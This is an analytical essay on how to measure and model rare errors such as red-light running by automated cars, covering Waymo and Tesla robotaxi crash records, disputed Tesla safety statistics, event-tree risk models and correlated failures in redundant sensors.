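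The descriptions are more useful for identifying kinds of error, although companies often repeat the same wording. Only 4 percent of the 2022 and 2023 reports had a distinct description. Another study in the same review classified the faults in the 2021 California reports and in more than ten hours of public road-test videos. In the reports, about 6 percent of the cases of inadequate software concerned traffic rules, a category that includes misread signals and failures to give way. The videos showed a similar pattern, which is some reassurance about the mix of errors but doesn't help estimate their rate per mile.

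Independent road testers can avoid some of these problems by applying one definition throughout and filming every intersection, but they struggle to drive enough miles to observe rare errors. If the software attempts to run a red light once every 20,000 miles, there is a 90 percent chance that no attempt will occur in a 2,000-mile test.

Crowd-sourced logs cover more miles, but they also include needless takeovers and omit errors that drivers avoid. A driver who knows that the car misbehaves at a certain intersection may switch the software off before reaching it, which lowers *a*. The same habit affects fleet-wide mileage totals, because owners choose where to use the software, while a driverless taxi must handle whatever is on its route.

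Engineers can remove needless takeovers from the count by replaying the scene in simulation. They start the simulation at the moment the driver intervened and let the software continue. According to Khan and colleagues, Waymo does this and disregards disengagements if nothing bad would have happened without them.

Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles, and drivers take over at 400 red lights. Replays show that the car would have stopped in 301 cases and run the light in the other 99. In one more case, the car ran a red light and the driver didn't prevent it. Without supervision, the software would therefore have run 100 red lights, or one per 20,000 miles, and the drivers prevented 99 percent of these violations. Counting every takeover as a prevented violation would have given a rate of about one per 5,000 miles.

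The result depends on what the company means by "bad". If it counts only the replays that end in a simulated collision, it will leave out most of the 99 red lights, because there was no cross traffic. To count basic errors, the company has to check whether the car broke the rule in the replay.

### From supervised miles to driverless cars

Tesla has used supervised driving to prepare for driverless operation. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-02* (May 2025) quoted the company as saying that supervised rides for its employees helped it "develop & validate" its driving networks. The argument for this practice is that supervised cars drive on far more roads than a test track can offer, and that each correction can reveal a fault while someone is there to prevent a crash.

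Supervised driving is a good way to find errors. It could even show that the software is ready to drive alone, if the company counted the violations the software attempted and found them rare enough. A low crash rate among supervised cars can't show this, because excellent software with inattentive drivers can have the same crash rate as mediocre software with attentive ones.

NHTSA evidently saw the difference, because it asked Tesla for separate performance thresholds with and without real-time supervision. It also asked how often people intervened, from inside the car or remotely, and whether Tesla was relying on data from customers' cars to validate the robotaxi.

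However, even if *c* was 99 percent, violations needn't become 100 times more frequent when the driver leaves, because both *a* and *k* may be lower in driverless taxis than in customers' cars. A taxi's operator can keep it off difficult roads, limit its speed and have it stop and wait for help. The software may also differ. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, says that the company's robotaxis use a modified version of Full Self-Driving.

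Waymo's record is mostly free of this problem. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) could count crashes per driverless mile without having to guess how many a driver had prevented.

### The early record of Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each car. *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that the monitor sat in the front passenger seat, and Electrek says the monitor had a finger on a kill switch. A monitor who can stop the car but not steer it should be able to stop a false start at a red light more easily than correct a drift into the wrong lane.

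Within weeks of the Austin launch, videos showed Tesla's robotaxis driving on the wrong side of the road and braking suddenly, and NHTSA contacted the company about them, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* (2026).

The 14 crashes up to mid-January 2026 happened with monitors aboard. That is one crash per 57,000 miles by Fortune's mileage estimate, or one per 30,000 by a lower estimate. Electrek pointed out that nobody outside Tesla knew how many other crashes the monitors had prevented.

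Tesla began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026. In the crash reports through September, Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes, all since May, and 19 crashes with monitors. The driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by then, or one crash per 83,000 miles.

Driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, and the newsletter therefore describes the robotaxis as becoming less safe. But the fleet was also growing fast. Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles on 22 July (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*) and 1 million by 3 September (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

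A straight line between those totals puts the fleet at about 500,000 miles at the end of July, which gives one crash per 57,000 miles up to then and one per 100,000 in August and September. The apparent improvement could easily be chance. If the crash rate hadn't changed, at least nine of the 24 crashes would fall in the first 500,000 miles about 12 percent of the time. Late reports could also raise the September count, but these figures don't show a deterioration.

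The crash rate also did not jump when Tesla removed the monitors. This is only weak evidence that they had been preventing few crashes, because most of the recorded crashes are of a kind that a monitor couldn't do much about. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026), an article that the outlet says it wrote with AI and then edited, gives a median pre-crash speed of 1 mile per hour across all 43 reports. In two of the Cybercab cases, another vehicle hit a stopped robotaxi. For crashes like these, *c* was probably close to zero from the start. The software and the service area had also changed, and Tesla presumably removed monitors first where it expected the fewest problems.

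Comparing the driverless cars with Tesla's supervised test cars is no easier. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes four crashes in the robotaxi service and four with human supervision. The robotaxi crashes all happened in Austin at 5 miles per hour or less, while one of the supervised cars crashed at 53 miles per hour in Philadelphia. The supervised cars were on faster roads, and NHTSA's rules don't require companies to report minor damage from Level 2 cars, so the supervised group will tend to look more dangerous whatever the driver does.

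Remote operators sometimes drive even the cars described as "driverless". Five of the 43 crashes happened while a remote operator was driving, two of them before the monitors left. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* describes one from July 2025, in which an operator took over at the monitor's request, accelerated, and drove the car over a kerb into a metal fence. UA.News' *Five Tesla robotaxi crashes recorded during remote control* describes two later cases, in which remotely driven cars touched a parked SUV at 0.4 miles per hour and a dumpster at 1 mile per hour.

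The formula leaves out crashes like these, in which the human who steps in causes the collision. Loynds notes that every takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision, but a takeover that goes well produces no crash report. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its remote operators step in, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of takeovers end in a crash. In at least four of the five cases, the robotaxi had already stopped or couldn't proceed. Remote operators may help free a stuck car, but someone called in after the car has stopped can't prevent a red-light violation that happens within two seconds.

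Tesla's own safety report is much more favourable. According to Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* (2026), which relays the report, the driverless fleet covered 3.1 million miles between 22 January and 18 October without injuring anyone, setting off an airbag or hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. The count includes crashes under remote control, but the injury figure covers only collisions in which the robotaxi made the first contact. It therefore excludes a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stopped robotaxi and the SUV's occupant went to hospital.

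Another case is harder to reconcile with zero injuries. In September 2026 a robotaxi in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour, and a rider reported seeking medical care, according to The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*. Tesla may not regard a pothole as a collision, or may not accept the rider's claim. A monitor may also have been aboard, in which case the miles wouldn't count as driverless.

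Even if every figure in Tesla's report is right, the report can't yet rule out a fairly high rate of running red lights. Suppose again that one violation in 20 causes a crash, and that half of those crashes set off an airbag. Software that attempted a violation every 83,000 miles, as in the 99 percent row of the first table, would run about 37 red lights in 3.1 million driverless miles. It would still have a 39 percent chance of causing no airbag crashes by running them.

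About 10 million driverless miles without such a crash would reduce that chance to 5 percent. Tesla claimed 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December 2026, but Kothari reports in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether the total included supervised driving.

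## Do automated cars make basic errors more often than human drivers?

Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. But nobody outside the companies knows whether automated cars run red lights more often than people do. Crash rates don't measure this, because a car can break a rule without hitting anything, as Waymo's taxis did when they passed stopped school buses.

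### Waymo's crash record

The strongest independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. Its researchers took the crash reports that companies filed with NHTSA from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and events that weren't real crashes, and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless taxis had 64 of these in about 50 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. IIHS estimates that this rate is 68 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same places and years. Crashes with injuries were 81 percent less frequent.

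Sixty-four crashes is few enough for chance to matter. If we take the human rate as exact, the Poisson method gives a 95 percent interval of 59 to 75 percent for the overall reduction. Waymo's crash rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but that sample was small.

Waymo publishes its own larger comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 in those four areas and Atlanta. Waymo uses police records and traffic data from the same counties to estimate how many crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance. It weights this estimate toward the parts of each city where its taxis drive most.

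| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected with human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | About 183 | About 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Airbag opens in any vehicle | About 80 | About 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | About 3 | About 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Injury in a crash between vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94 to 98% |

Waymo gives the intersection counts directly, and the other counts are calculated from its percentages. The intervals are again calculated as if the human rate were exact. The method comes from peer-reviewed papers by Waymo's own researchers. The latest, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

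These comparisons could be too favourable to Waymo, partly because the company raises the human injury rate to account for crashes that aren't reported to the police. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82.

Driverless taxis also often travel without passengers, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that 52 percent of driverless crashes involved a car with no passenger. Among the driverless crashes that Jang compared with human ones, 28 percent injured somebody. The share was 44 percent when the driverless car carried a passenger, and 66 percent for human-driven cars. If the same 44-to-28 ratio applied to the IIHS data and every taxi had carried a passenger, the 81 percent reduction in injury crashes would shrink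 to about 70 percent.

Car age seems to matter less. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, a 2026 paper, summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90 percent fewer than people driving latest-generation cars.

The human average also includes drunk and drowsy drivers. Waymo argues that a comparison with unimpaired drivers would be valuable but that local data on how far they drive are hard to get. Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars* (2024) cites Koopman's estimate that unimpaired drivers travel roughly 200 million miles per death, nearly three times the average for all drivers. If serious injuries followed the same pattern, unimpaired drivers would have had about 21 crashes of the kind in the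 table's third row, and Waymo's three would still be 86 percent fewer.

None of these corrections comes close to reversing the result, so I consider Waymo's lower crash rate well established in the cities where it has driven most. I can't extend this finding to other companies because both comparisons depend on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily, and IIHS found no other company that did the same.

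The intersection figures are the most relevant to red lights, since a car that drives into cross traffic tends to cause this kind of crash. Even if all 15 injury crashes came from a taxi running a red light, that would be only one per 18 million miles. But harmless violations could be much more common. If, as in earlier examples, one violation in 20 causes a crash and half of those crashes injure somebody, 15 injury crashes would correspond to 600 violations, or one every 450,000 miles.

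There is less evidence about wrong-lane errors. Waymo's taxis had nine head-on crashes in which an airbag opened, against an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance. These counts include crashes that the other driver caused, and excluding such crashes can change the results considerably. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle in front about 12 times for every 100 times that another vehicle hit them from behind.

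### Tesla's claims and the dispute over them

Tesla's finance chief reportedly called a car using Full Self-Driving "10x safer" than a human-driven car, and Elon Musk displayed a chart with the claim "85% less crashes". On 28 May 2026, Reuters published an investigation of Tesla's statistics. Senators Markey and Blumenthal raised its findings in their June letter to NHTSA.

According to the letter, Tesla counted crashes in its own cars in which an airbag opened, but compared them with federal data on crashes after which a vehicle needed towing, which include many milder crashes. Tesla could have used federal airbag data instead. The senators also object that Tesla compared its cars with the whole American fleet, which is much older and has fewer modern safety features. They asked NHTSA to say by 6 July whether it had evaluated Tesla's claims. Neither NHTSA nor Tesla is known to have replied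 publicly.

The definition of a crash can affect the measured crash rate more than any difference between drivers. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* (Goodall, 2023) used a study that had recorded about 3,500 Americans driving their own cars. After weighting for age, these drivers had 27 airbag crashes per 100 million miles, but 668 crashes that were severe or serious enough to report to the police. The same drivers' crash rate is therefore about 25 times lower under the narrower definition.

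Goodall mainly examined an older Tesla claim about Autopilot, the company's more basic driver-assistance system. In Tesla's reports from July 2018 to March 2021, cars using Autopilot crashed 43 percent less often per mile than Teslas driven with only active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking. But drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads.

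Goodall's adjustment works as follows for the first quarter of 2021, when Autopilot's rate was 23.9 crashes per 100 million miles. About 93 percent of Autopilot miles were on freeways, and drivers in the recorded study crashed 2.01 times as often per mile on other roads. If *f* is Autopilot's freeway rate, then

0.93 × *f* + 0.07 × 2.01 × *f* = 23.9,

so *f* is 22.3 and the rate on other roads is 44.9. Ordinary driving in the recorded study was 28 percent freeway and 72 percent other roads. With that mix, Autopilot's rate would have been 38.6. The same steps barely change the rate for manual driving, from 48.8 to 49.5, because its mix of roads was already close to normal. Autopilot's advantage that quarter therefore falls from 51 percent to 22 percent. Over all eleven quarters it falls from 43 percent to 10 percent, and in two of them Autopilot comes out worse.

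These results are approximate. The road mix came from a study of 28 cars, 25 of them Teslas, in and around Boston, and Goodall had to assume that the 2.01 ratio also held for Teslas. Driver age also distorts comparisons between Teslas and the general public. Drivers under 25 crashed more than twice as often as average, but they made up only 0.7 percent of Tesla owners in one survey, compared with 12 percent of licensed drivers. Adjusting for age raised Tesla's crash rates by about 11 percent.

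Readers can make a similar adjustment for Full Self-Driving (Supervised) using Tesla's European evidence page, *Article 39*, which gives the following rates of major collisions per million miles in North America in 2025.

| Type of road | Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | Manual driving with active safety features | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highways | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Main through roads | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
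| Busier local roads | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Minor local roads | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |

Across all roads, Full Self-Driving's collision rate is 61 percent lower than that of manual driving. But 63 percent of its miles were on highways, compared with 46 percent for manual driving. With the same mix of roads as manual driving, its rate would be 48 percent lower. This correction is smaller than Goodall's because people now use the software on many kinds of road. Compared with Teslas without active safety features, which are mostly early models, Full Self-Driving's collision rate is 83 percent lower before adjusting for road mix.

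The remaining 48 percent may be partly real, but it describes the software together with a supervising driver. Tesla, the source of all these figures, also acknowledges that it didn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation. Drivers may switch the software off when conditions get hard, so that more of the dangerous miles are counted as manual driving.

### What a 99 percent pass rate means

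For the tests behind *Article 39*, Tesla's safety drivers repeatedly drove fixed routes in Amsterdam, Barcelona, Rome, Paris, Munich and Copenhagen. Each encounter with a feature such as a traffic light or roundabout counted as one test. The software passed if it handled the encounter safely and legally without a takeover, and failed if the driver had to take over to keep the car safe or prevent a traffic violation.

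The software passed about 99 percent of over 230,000 tests, but the total is dominated by easier tasks such as passing bus stops.

| Test | Failures | Tests | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus stops | 8 | 18,749 | 99.96% |
| Crosswalks | 161 | 47,474 | 99.66% |
| Intersections | 572 | 73,230 | 99.22% |
| Traffic lights | 846 | 34,024 | 97.51% |
| Stop signs | 191 | 2,707 | 92.94% |

Drivers therefore had to take over at about one traffic light in 40 and one stop sign in 14. Traffic lights made up 15 percent of the tests but 37 percent of the failures.

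Tesla's published totals don't show how many of these failures, one for every 40 lights, were attempts to run a red light. Some of the lights must have been green, and a takeover could have followed a different mistake, such as stopping in the wrong place. If half the lights were red, the software could have tried to run anywhere from none to 5 percent of them.

A 99 percent pass rate would be poor even for red lights alone, because a car that met 6,000 red lights a year would fail at 60 of them.

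Tesla classed none of the 846 traffic-light failures as safety-critical, but trained drivers were there to intervene, so this doesn't show what would have happened without them. Tesla chose difficult routes and says it had not trained the software on them, so failures may be rarer in ordinary driving. The cars drove the six routes 611 times in all, so many of the failures could have come from the same few lights.

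Tesla also reports about 1 million miles of supervised testing across Europe without a collision that its software caused. *Article 39* gives collision rates for European customers driving their own Teslas with active safety features. At those rates, those drivers would have about one major or minor collision over that distance on average, and about a one-in-three chance of having none.

### Why red-light running is hard to compare

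Human drivers run red lights too, but often by entering just after the light changes. Suppose a driver is travelling at 30 miles per hour, 60 metres from the stop line, when the light turns yellow. They could stop comfortably but decide to keep going. They reach the line after about 4.5 seconds, so if the yellow lasts 3.5 seconds, they enter one second into the red. This is illegal and sometimes dangerous, but many intersections reduce the risk by keeping the cross traffic's light red for a moment after the change. A car that sets off 20 seconds into the red may meet cross traffic moving at full speed.

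The Model Y's owner described an error of the second kind. People make these errors too, usually because they are distracted, impaired or looking at the wrong signal. A fair comparison has to count the two kinds separately.

Traffic engineers usually count human violations with cameras or observers at chosen intersections and report them per hour or per thousand vehicles. Neither rate is a probability of failure on demand. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera records 300,000 vehicles passing through an intersection, with 300 violations, three of them long after the light changed. The overall rate is one violation per 1,000 vehicles. But most of those vehicles had a green light or were waiting behind another car, so their drivers could not have run a light that had long been red. If 30,000 drivers were first in line at a red light, the rate of long-red violations among them was one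 in 10,000, a tenth of the overall rate from the same recording.

No known published figure for automated cars matches either rate. Crash reports and complaints miss many violations, supervising drivers prevent others, and neither Waymo nor Tesla publishes how many red lights its cars encounter.

A better method would be to have ordinary drivers drive Tesla's fixed routes, with independent observers scoring them and the software by the same rules. The observers would need to record the colour of each light, how long it had been red and whether the car was first in line. Whenever a person took over from the software, they would also have to judge what would have happened otherwise. A test of this size could detect errors that happen at one red light in a few thousand, but not at one in a million. For rarer errors, cities could use red-light cameras to compare driverless taxis with other traffic,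 provided the companies disclosed how often their taxis passed each camera.

### One fatal error in 10 billion decisions?

A well-known kind of estimate makes human drivers look almost perfect. American traffic kills roughly one person per 100 million miles. If drivers make 100 decisions per mile, they make about one fatal error per 10 billion decisions. By comparison, a very good image-recognition program might be wrong once in 1,000 images.

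The death rate is about right. Brookings gives 1.35 deaths per 100 million miles for 2022, which would change the estimate to one fatal error in 7.4 billion decisions. But the figure of 100 decisions per mile is a guess, equivalent to one every 1.2 seconds at 30 miles per hour. With one important decision per mile, the answer would be one in 74 million. With ten decisions a second at the same speed, as for software that processes ten camera images a second, it would be one in 89 billion. There is no natural way to count decisions, so the long string of nines depends largely on how they are counted, a problem that measuring deaths per mile avoids.

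A bigger weakness is that the estimate includes only fatal errors. The drivers in Goodall's data had 2,602 crashes of all severities per 100 million miles, about 1,900 times the death rate. At 100 decisions per mile, that is one crash per 3.8 million decisions. Errors that cause no crash must be even more common, because other drivers brake in time or the road happens to be empty.

The estimate therefore shows that automated cars must kill very rarely to match human drivers. But it shouldn't be compared with the share of traffic lights that software misreads, because most misreadings, like most human errors, don't kill anyone.

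### Fewer crashes, stranger errors

Matthew Wansley, a law professor quoted by Brookings, points out that automated cars "will make errors that human drivers would not make". They also avoid many common human errors, because software doesn't get drunk, fall asleep or look at a phone. Avoiding those errors can improve safety more than the car's own unusual errors reduce it.

Suppose that, over the same distance, human drivers cause 100 injury crashes and automated cars cause 19, including one by human drivers and four by automated cars that result from driving through a light that has been red for a long time. The automated cars cause 81 percent fewer injury crashes overall, even though they cause four times as many through this basic error.

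Waymo's crash record is compatible with its taxis making basic errors more often than human drivers, at least errors that seldom injure anyone. It is equally compatible with the taxis running fewer red lights than people do.

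## How should a risk model include errors that cannot be ruled out?

A risk model for automated cars should give running a red light its own probability, even a very small one. The simplest way to do this is an *event tree*, which starts with the occasions on which an error could happen and multiplies by the probability of each further step towards harm. For red lights,

expected injury crashes = *N* × *p* × *u* × *t* × *h*.

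Here *N* is the number of approaches to a red light and *p* is the probability of failure on demand. The other letters are the probabilities that nobody stops the car in time (*u*), that it then hits conflicting traffic (*t*), and that the crash injures somebody (*h*).

The table works through the tree for a driverless fleet that covers 1 billion miles, with invented probabilities.

| Step | Value | Expected number |
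|---|---|---|
| Approaches to a red light | 0.5 per mile | 500 million |
| The software tries to run the light | 1 in a million | 500 |
| Nobody stops the car | 100% | 500 violations |
| The car hits conflicting traffic | 2% | 10 crashes |
| The crash injures somebody | 50% | 5 injury crashes |

With a supervising driver who caught 99 percent of the attempts, the same software would run five lights and cause 0.1 crashes.

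Five injury crashes per billion miles is about 1 percent of the human rate of 56 per 100 million miles, which covers crashes of every kind. If the software failed at one red light in 100,000, this error alone would cause injury crashes at 9 percent of the human rate. At one in 10,000, the figure would be 89 percent, so a failure probability that sounds tiny can determine whether the car is safer than a human driver.

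### What a zero hides

Leaving the error out of the model is the same as setting *p* to zero. This makes the total five injury crashes too low and the model useless for comparing remedies. Suppose engineers made the car brake when it detected cross traffic after wrongly setting off, and this halved *t* to 1 percent. This would prevent five crashes per billion miles, but a model with *p* at zero would show no benefit. It would also show no extra risk from doubling the fleet or sending it through more intersections.

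If a risk model assigns an error a probability of zero, no evidence can raise it. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of a hypothesis by how well the hypothesis fits the data, and zero times anything is zero. An analyst who is certain that the car never runs red lights would have to dismiss every report that it ran one as a mistake.

Leaving a hazard out can still be reasonable, but only after checking that its risk is small. Werling and colleagues, who describe BMW's safety work, check this by assuming that the system fails every time. For example, they estimate that a tree falls onto a German motorway just in front of the car once in about 170 million hours of driving. They assume that the car never reacts and put the chance of a severe injury at one in ten, which gives 0.6 severe injuries per billion hours. That is 0.4 percent of the human rate in their illustrative figures,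 so they accept the risk without adding protection. Red lights would fail this check because a car meets about 15 an hour.

Each probability in the tree must also be conditional on the steps before it. Suppose that one approach in ten is at rush hour with the sun low, and that on those approaches the software is ten times more likely to fail and three times more likely to meet cross traffic than on the others. The true number of crashes would then be 1.7 times the estimate from multiplying the average failure probability by the average chance of cross traffic.

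### Published models

Researchers have built more detailed versions of this calculation, although none of the models below treats red lights separately.

*MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022) calculates the rate of collisions caused by perception errors. (MTBF stands for mean time between failures.) It multiplies the rate of perception errors by the probability that the car is in a situation where such an error would cause a collision. The worked example covers cars following other cars on German motorways, and counts a situation as dangerous if the car in front is braking or if the gap is closing so fast that the cars could collide within five seconds.

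In recorded traffic, cars are in situations where a severe perception miss would lead to a collision about 20 percent of the time, so about one in five such misses would cause one. Human drivers on German motorways cause one accident with severe or fatal injuries per 130,000 hours. To match that, an automated car could have at most one severe miss per 26,000 hours.

Oboril and colleagues then tried the model on a research detector that uses only a laser scanner. In 1.4 hours of recordings, the detector had three severe misses lasting 17 frames in total. They counted each frame as a separate error, which gives 12.1 errors an hour (the paper prints "per second") and a severe collision every 25 minutes. Counting each miss as one error would give a severe collision every 2.3 hours. They acknowledge that the duration of errors matters and that a commercial system would perform far better, so the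 result illustrates the method and does not estimate the risk of any car on sale.

The model makes two strong assumptions: that perception errors are independent of dangerous situations, and that the planning software makes no mistakes. Oboril and colleagues justify the second by assuming that the car follows Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules that keep a safe distance as long as perception is correct. This second assumption would leave out every case in which the car correctly reads a red light and goes anyway.

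Two of the same researchers later worked on a model that includes planning errors, and those errors mattered most in it. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) describes a drive as a random sequence of eight states. In each state, the car is at an intersection or between intersections, fast or slow, and braking or not braking. The paper uses recordings of human drivers to estimate how often cars move between these states. A hazard is anything that requires braking, and an accident can happen only in a braking state.

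They ran the model for 9,100 hours of driving, a little over a year without a break, under different assumptions.

| What can fail | Serious accident | Minor accident |
|---|---|---|
| Perception overlooks 1 hazard in 1,000, planning is perfect | 0.1% | 0.12% |
| Planning fails at a rate of 0.00001, perception is perfect | 1.2% | Just over 2% |

Popov and colleagues describe the difference as two orders of magnitude, but in these figures it is a factor of about 12 to 17. The difference depends on the values they chose to compare, since one input is a probability per hazard and the other is a rate over time. The first row also treats perception leniently by assuming that the car notices every overlooked hazard after a short delay and that no accident can happen in the meantime. The finding is a good reason to include planning errors, but weak evidence that they outnumber perception errors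 in real cars.

In this model, a car waiting at a red light would count as slow and not braking, a state without hazards. The false start the Model Y's owner described could therefore not directly cause an accident in the model. Popov and colleagues say analysts can add further kinds of hazard, and false starts would need to be added.

A detailed risk model is useful before a company has enough driving data to measure its accident rate precisely, when engineers have to decide how reliable each part must be. Once the company has that much data, simply counting accidents gives a more certain answer than feeding the same data into the model.

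Werling and colleagues use their framework in this way for a BMW system that drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres per hour. They start with a limit on injuries and work backwards to how often the system may fail. In one illustrative example, the car in front steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. The example assumes that this happens once in 50 hours, that a car that doesn't react always crashes, and that one crash in ten is fatal. To keep fatal accidents in this scenario to at most one per billion hours, the system can fail no more than once in 2 million encounters.

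The same calculation works for red lights. If a company allowed one injury crash per billion miles from this error, and the other numbers in the table stayed the same, *p* could be at most one in 5 million.

Once the design exists, Werling and colleagues replace the tree's yes-or-no branches with a simulation. It draws random values for inputs such as the car's speed, the obstacle's position and the distance at which each sensor detects it, then calculates the collision speed and the chance of injury. A late detection may still let the car slow down before impact, but a simple tree would count it as a complete failure. At red lights, the simulation could similarly distinguish a car that creeps over the line from one that enters at full speed.

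### When the rate itself is uncertain

Suppose an analyst is 90 percent confident that a car runs one red light in 100 million, but sees a 10 percent chance that the rate is really one in 100,000, perhaps because the tests left out some kind of signal. The average is

0.9 × 0.00000001 + 0.1 × 0.00001 = 0.000001009,

or about one in a million. The doubtful case supplies 99 percent of it. If the analyst used only the more likely rate, the estimate would be 100 times too low.

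This average gives the same expected number of violations as a known rate of one in a million, but the likely outcomes are very different. Over 500 million approaches, a fleet with the known rate would run about 500 lights, give or take 50. A fleet with the uncertain rate would probably run about five, with a one-in-ten chance of about 5,000, and would almost never run close to 500. Adding cars doesn't reduce this risk by averaging, because they all have the same software and the same unknown rate. A published estimate should therefore include the bad case and its probability as well as the average.

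Testing is most useful when it can rule out the bad case. If the fleet approached 300,000 red lights without running any, the probability of the bad case would fall from 10 percent to about 0.6 percent, and the average failure rate would fall to about one in 15 million approaches. This test would take only 600,000 miles of driving. But if the fleet ran a single light in that distance, the probability of the bad case would rise to 85 percent.

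The result depends heavily on the 10 percent, which is a judgement. At 1 percent, the average would be about one in 9 million. No formula gives the right value, but zero is the least defensible choice for software that nobody can test on every input.

Werling and colleagues build some caution into each estimate. If a sensor fails *k* times in *n* trials, they estimate its failure probability as (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) instead of *k*/*n*. A sensor with no failures in 1,000 trials then gets a probability of about one in 1,000 instead of zero. This accounts for the limited number of trials, but not for the possibility that the trials were unlike real driving.

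### Two channels are rarely independent

Adding a second detector makes a failure rarer, but it helps much less if the same cause can make both detectors fail. Suppose that each detector misreads one red light in 10,000, and the car runs the light only if both are wrong. If their errors are independent, that happens once in 100 million approaches. But if 5 percent of each detector's failures have a cause that makes both fail, such as a dirty windscreen in front of two cameras, the shared failures alone occur five times in a million approaches.

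Gottschalk and colleagues give a formula for this. If each channel fails with a small probability *q* and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*, then

probability that both fail ≈ *ρ* × *q* + *q*².

The first term dominates when *ρ* is larger than *q*. The table shows the formula's results for the fleet with 500 million approaches.

| Correlation between the channels' errors | Both fail | Violations |
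|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 5 |
| 0.01 | 1 in a million | About 500 |
| 0.05 | 5 in a million | About 2,500 |
| 0.57 | 57 in a million | About 28,500 |

The last row uses the correlation of nearly 0.6 that Gottschalk and colleagues found between networks trained on separate images of handwritten letters. The correlation was 0.71 when the networks were trained on the same images. Using different structures or random starting values made almost no difference. In a second test, with small photographs of animals and vehicles, the correlation stayed at 0.65 or above.

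Training networks to make less similar errors worked, but it also made their errors more frequent. Showing each network a three-dimensional digit from a different direction, as a rough stand-in for different sensors, also helped, but not enough to give the full benefit of independent errors. These networks misread about one letter in ten, so the correlation between the very rare errors of a good driving system could be quite different.

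Engineers would need hundreds of millions of test cases to show that the correlation between failures is low enough for the pair to reach one failure in 100 million. Testing the pair directly would take about as many, so redundancy would not reduce the amount of testing unless engineers had some other reason to believe the failures were independent.

Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance and automated driving systems, builds one perception system that uses only cameras and another that uses only radar and laser scanners. Each is meant to be able to support driving without the other. The two should seldom fail together for physical reasons, such as glare, which blinds a camera but not a radar. The company can therefore validate each system with far less driving than the combination would need. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-Driving Cars* (2017), by Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and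 Shashua of Mobileye, sets out the statistical argument, which requires only that joint failures be at most some constant *c* times as frequent as independence would imply.

This argument is sensible for detecting vehicles and pedestrians if *c* is small. In the 5 percent example above, *c* would be 500. The argument is much weaker for traffic lights, because radar and laser scanners can't detect the colour of a lamp. A second source for the colour would have to be another camera, a radio message from the signal, or an inference from how other cars are moving.

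*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program without working together, and Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed, but at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more often than if their failures had been independent. The programmers had made different mistakes, but many of them had trouble with the same inputs. Similarly, a dim lamp with the sun behind it could make two neural networks fail together, even if different teams had trained them.

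Voting among three channels has the same weakness. Werling and colleagues describe an emergency braking design in which a camera, a radar and a laser scanner each check the path ahead, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect an obstacle. This also prevents one faulty sensor from braking for nothing. If the channels fail independently with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃, the vote fails with probability

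*p*₁*p*₂ + *p*₁*p*₃ + *p*₂*p*₃ − 2*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃.

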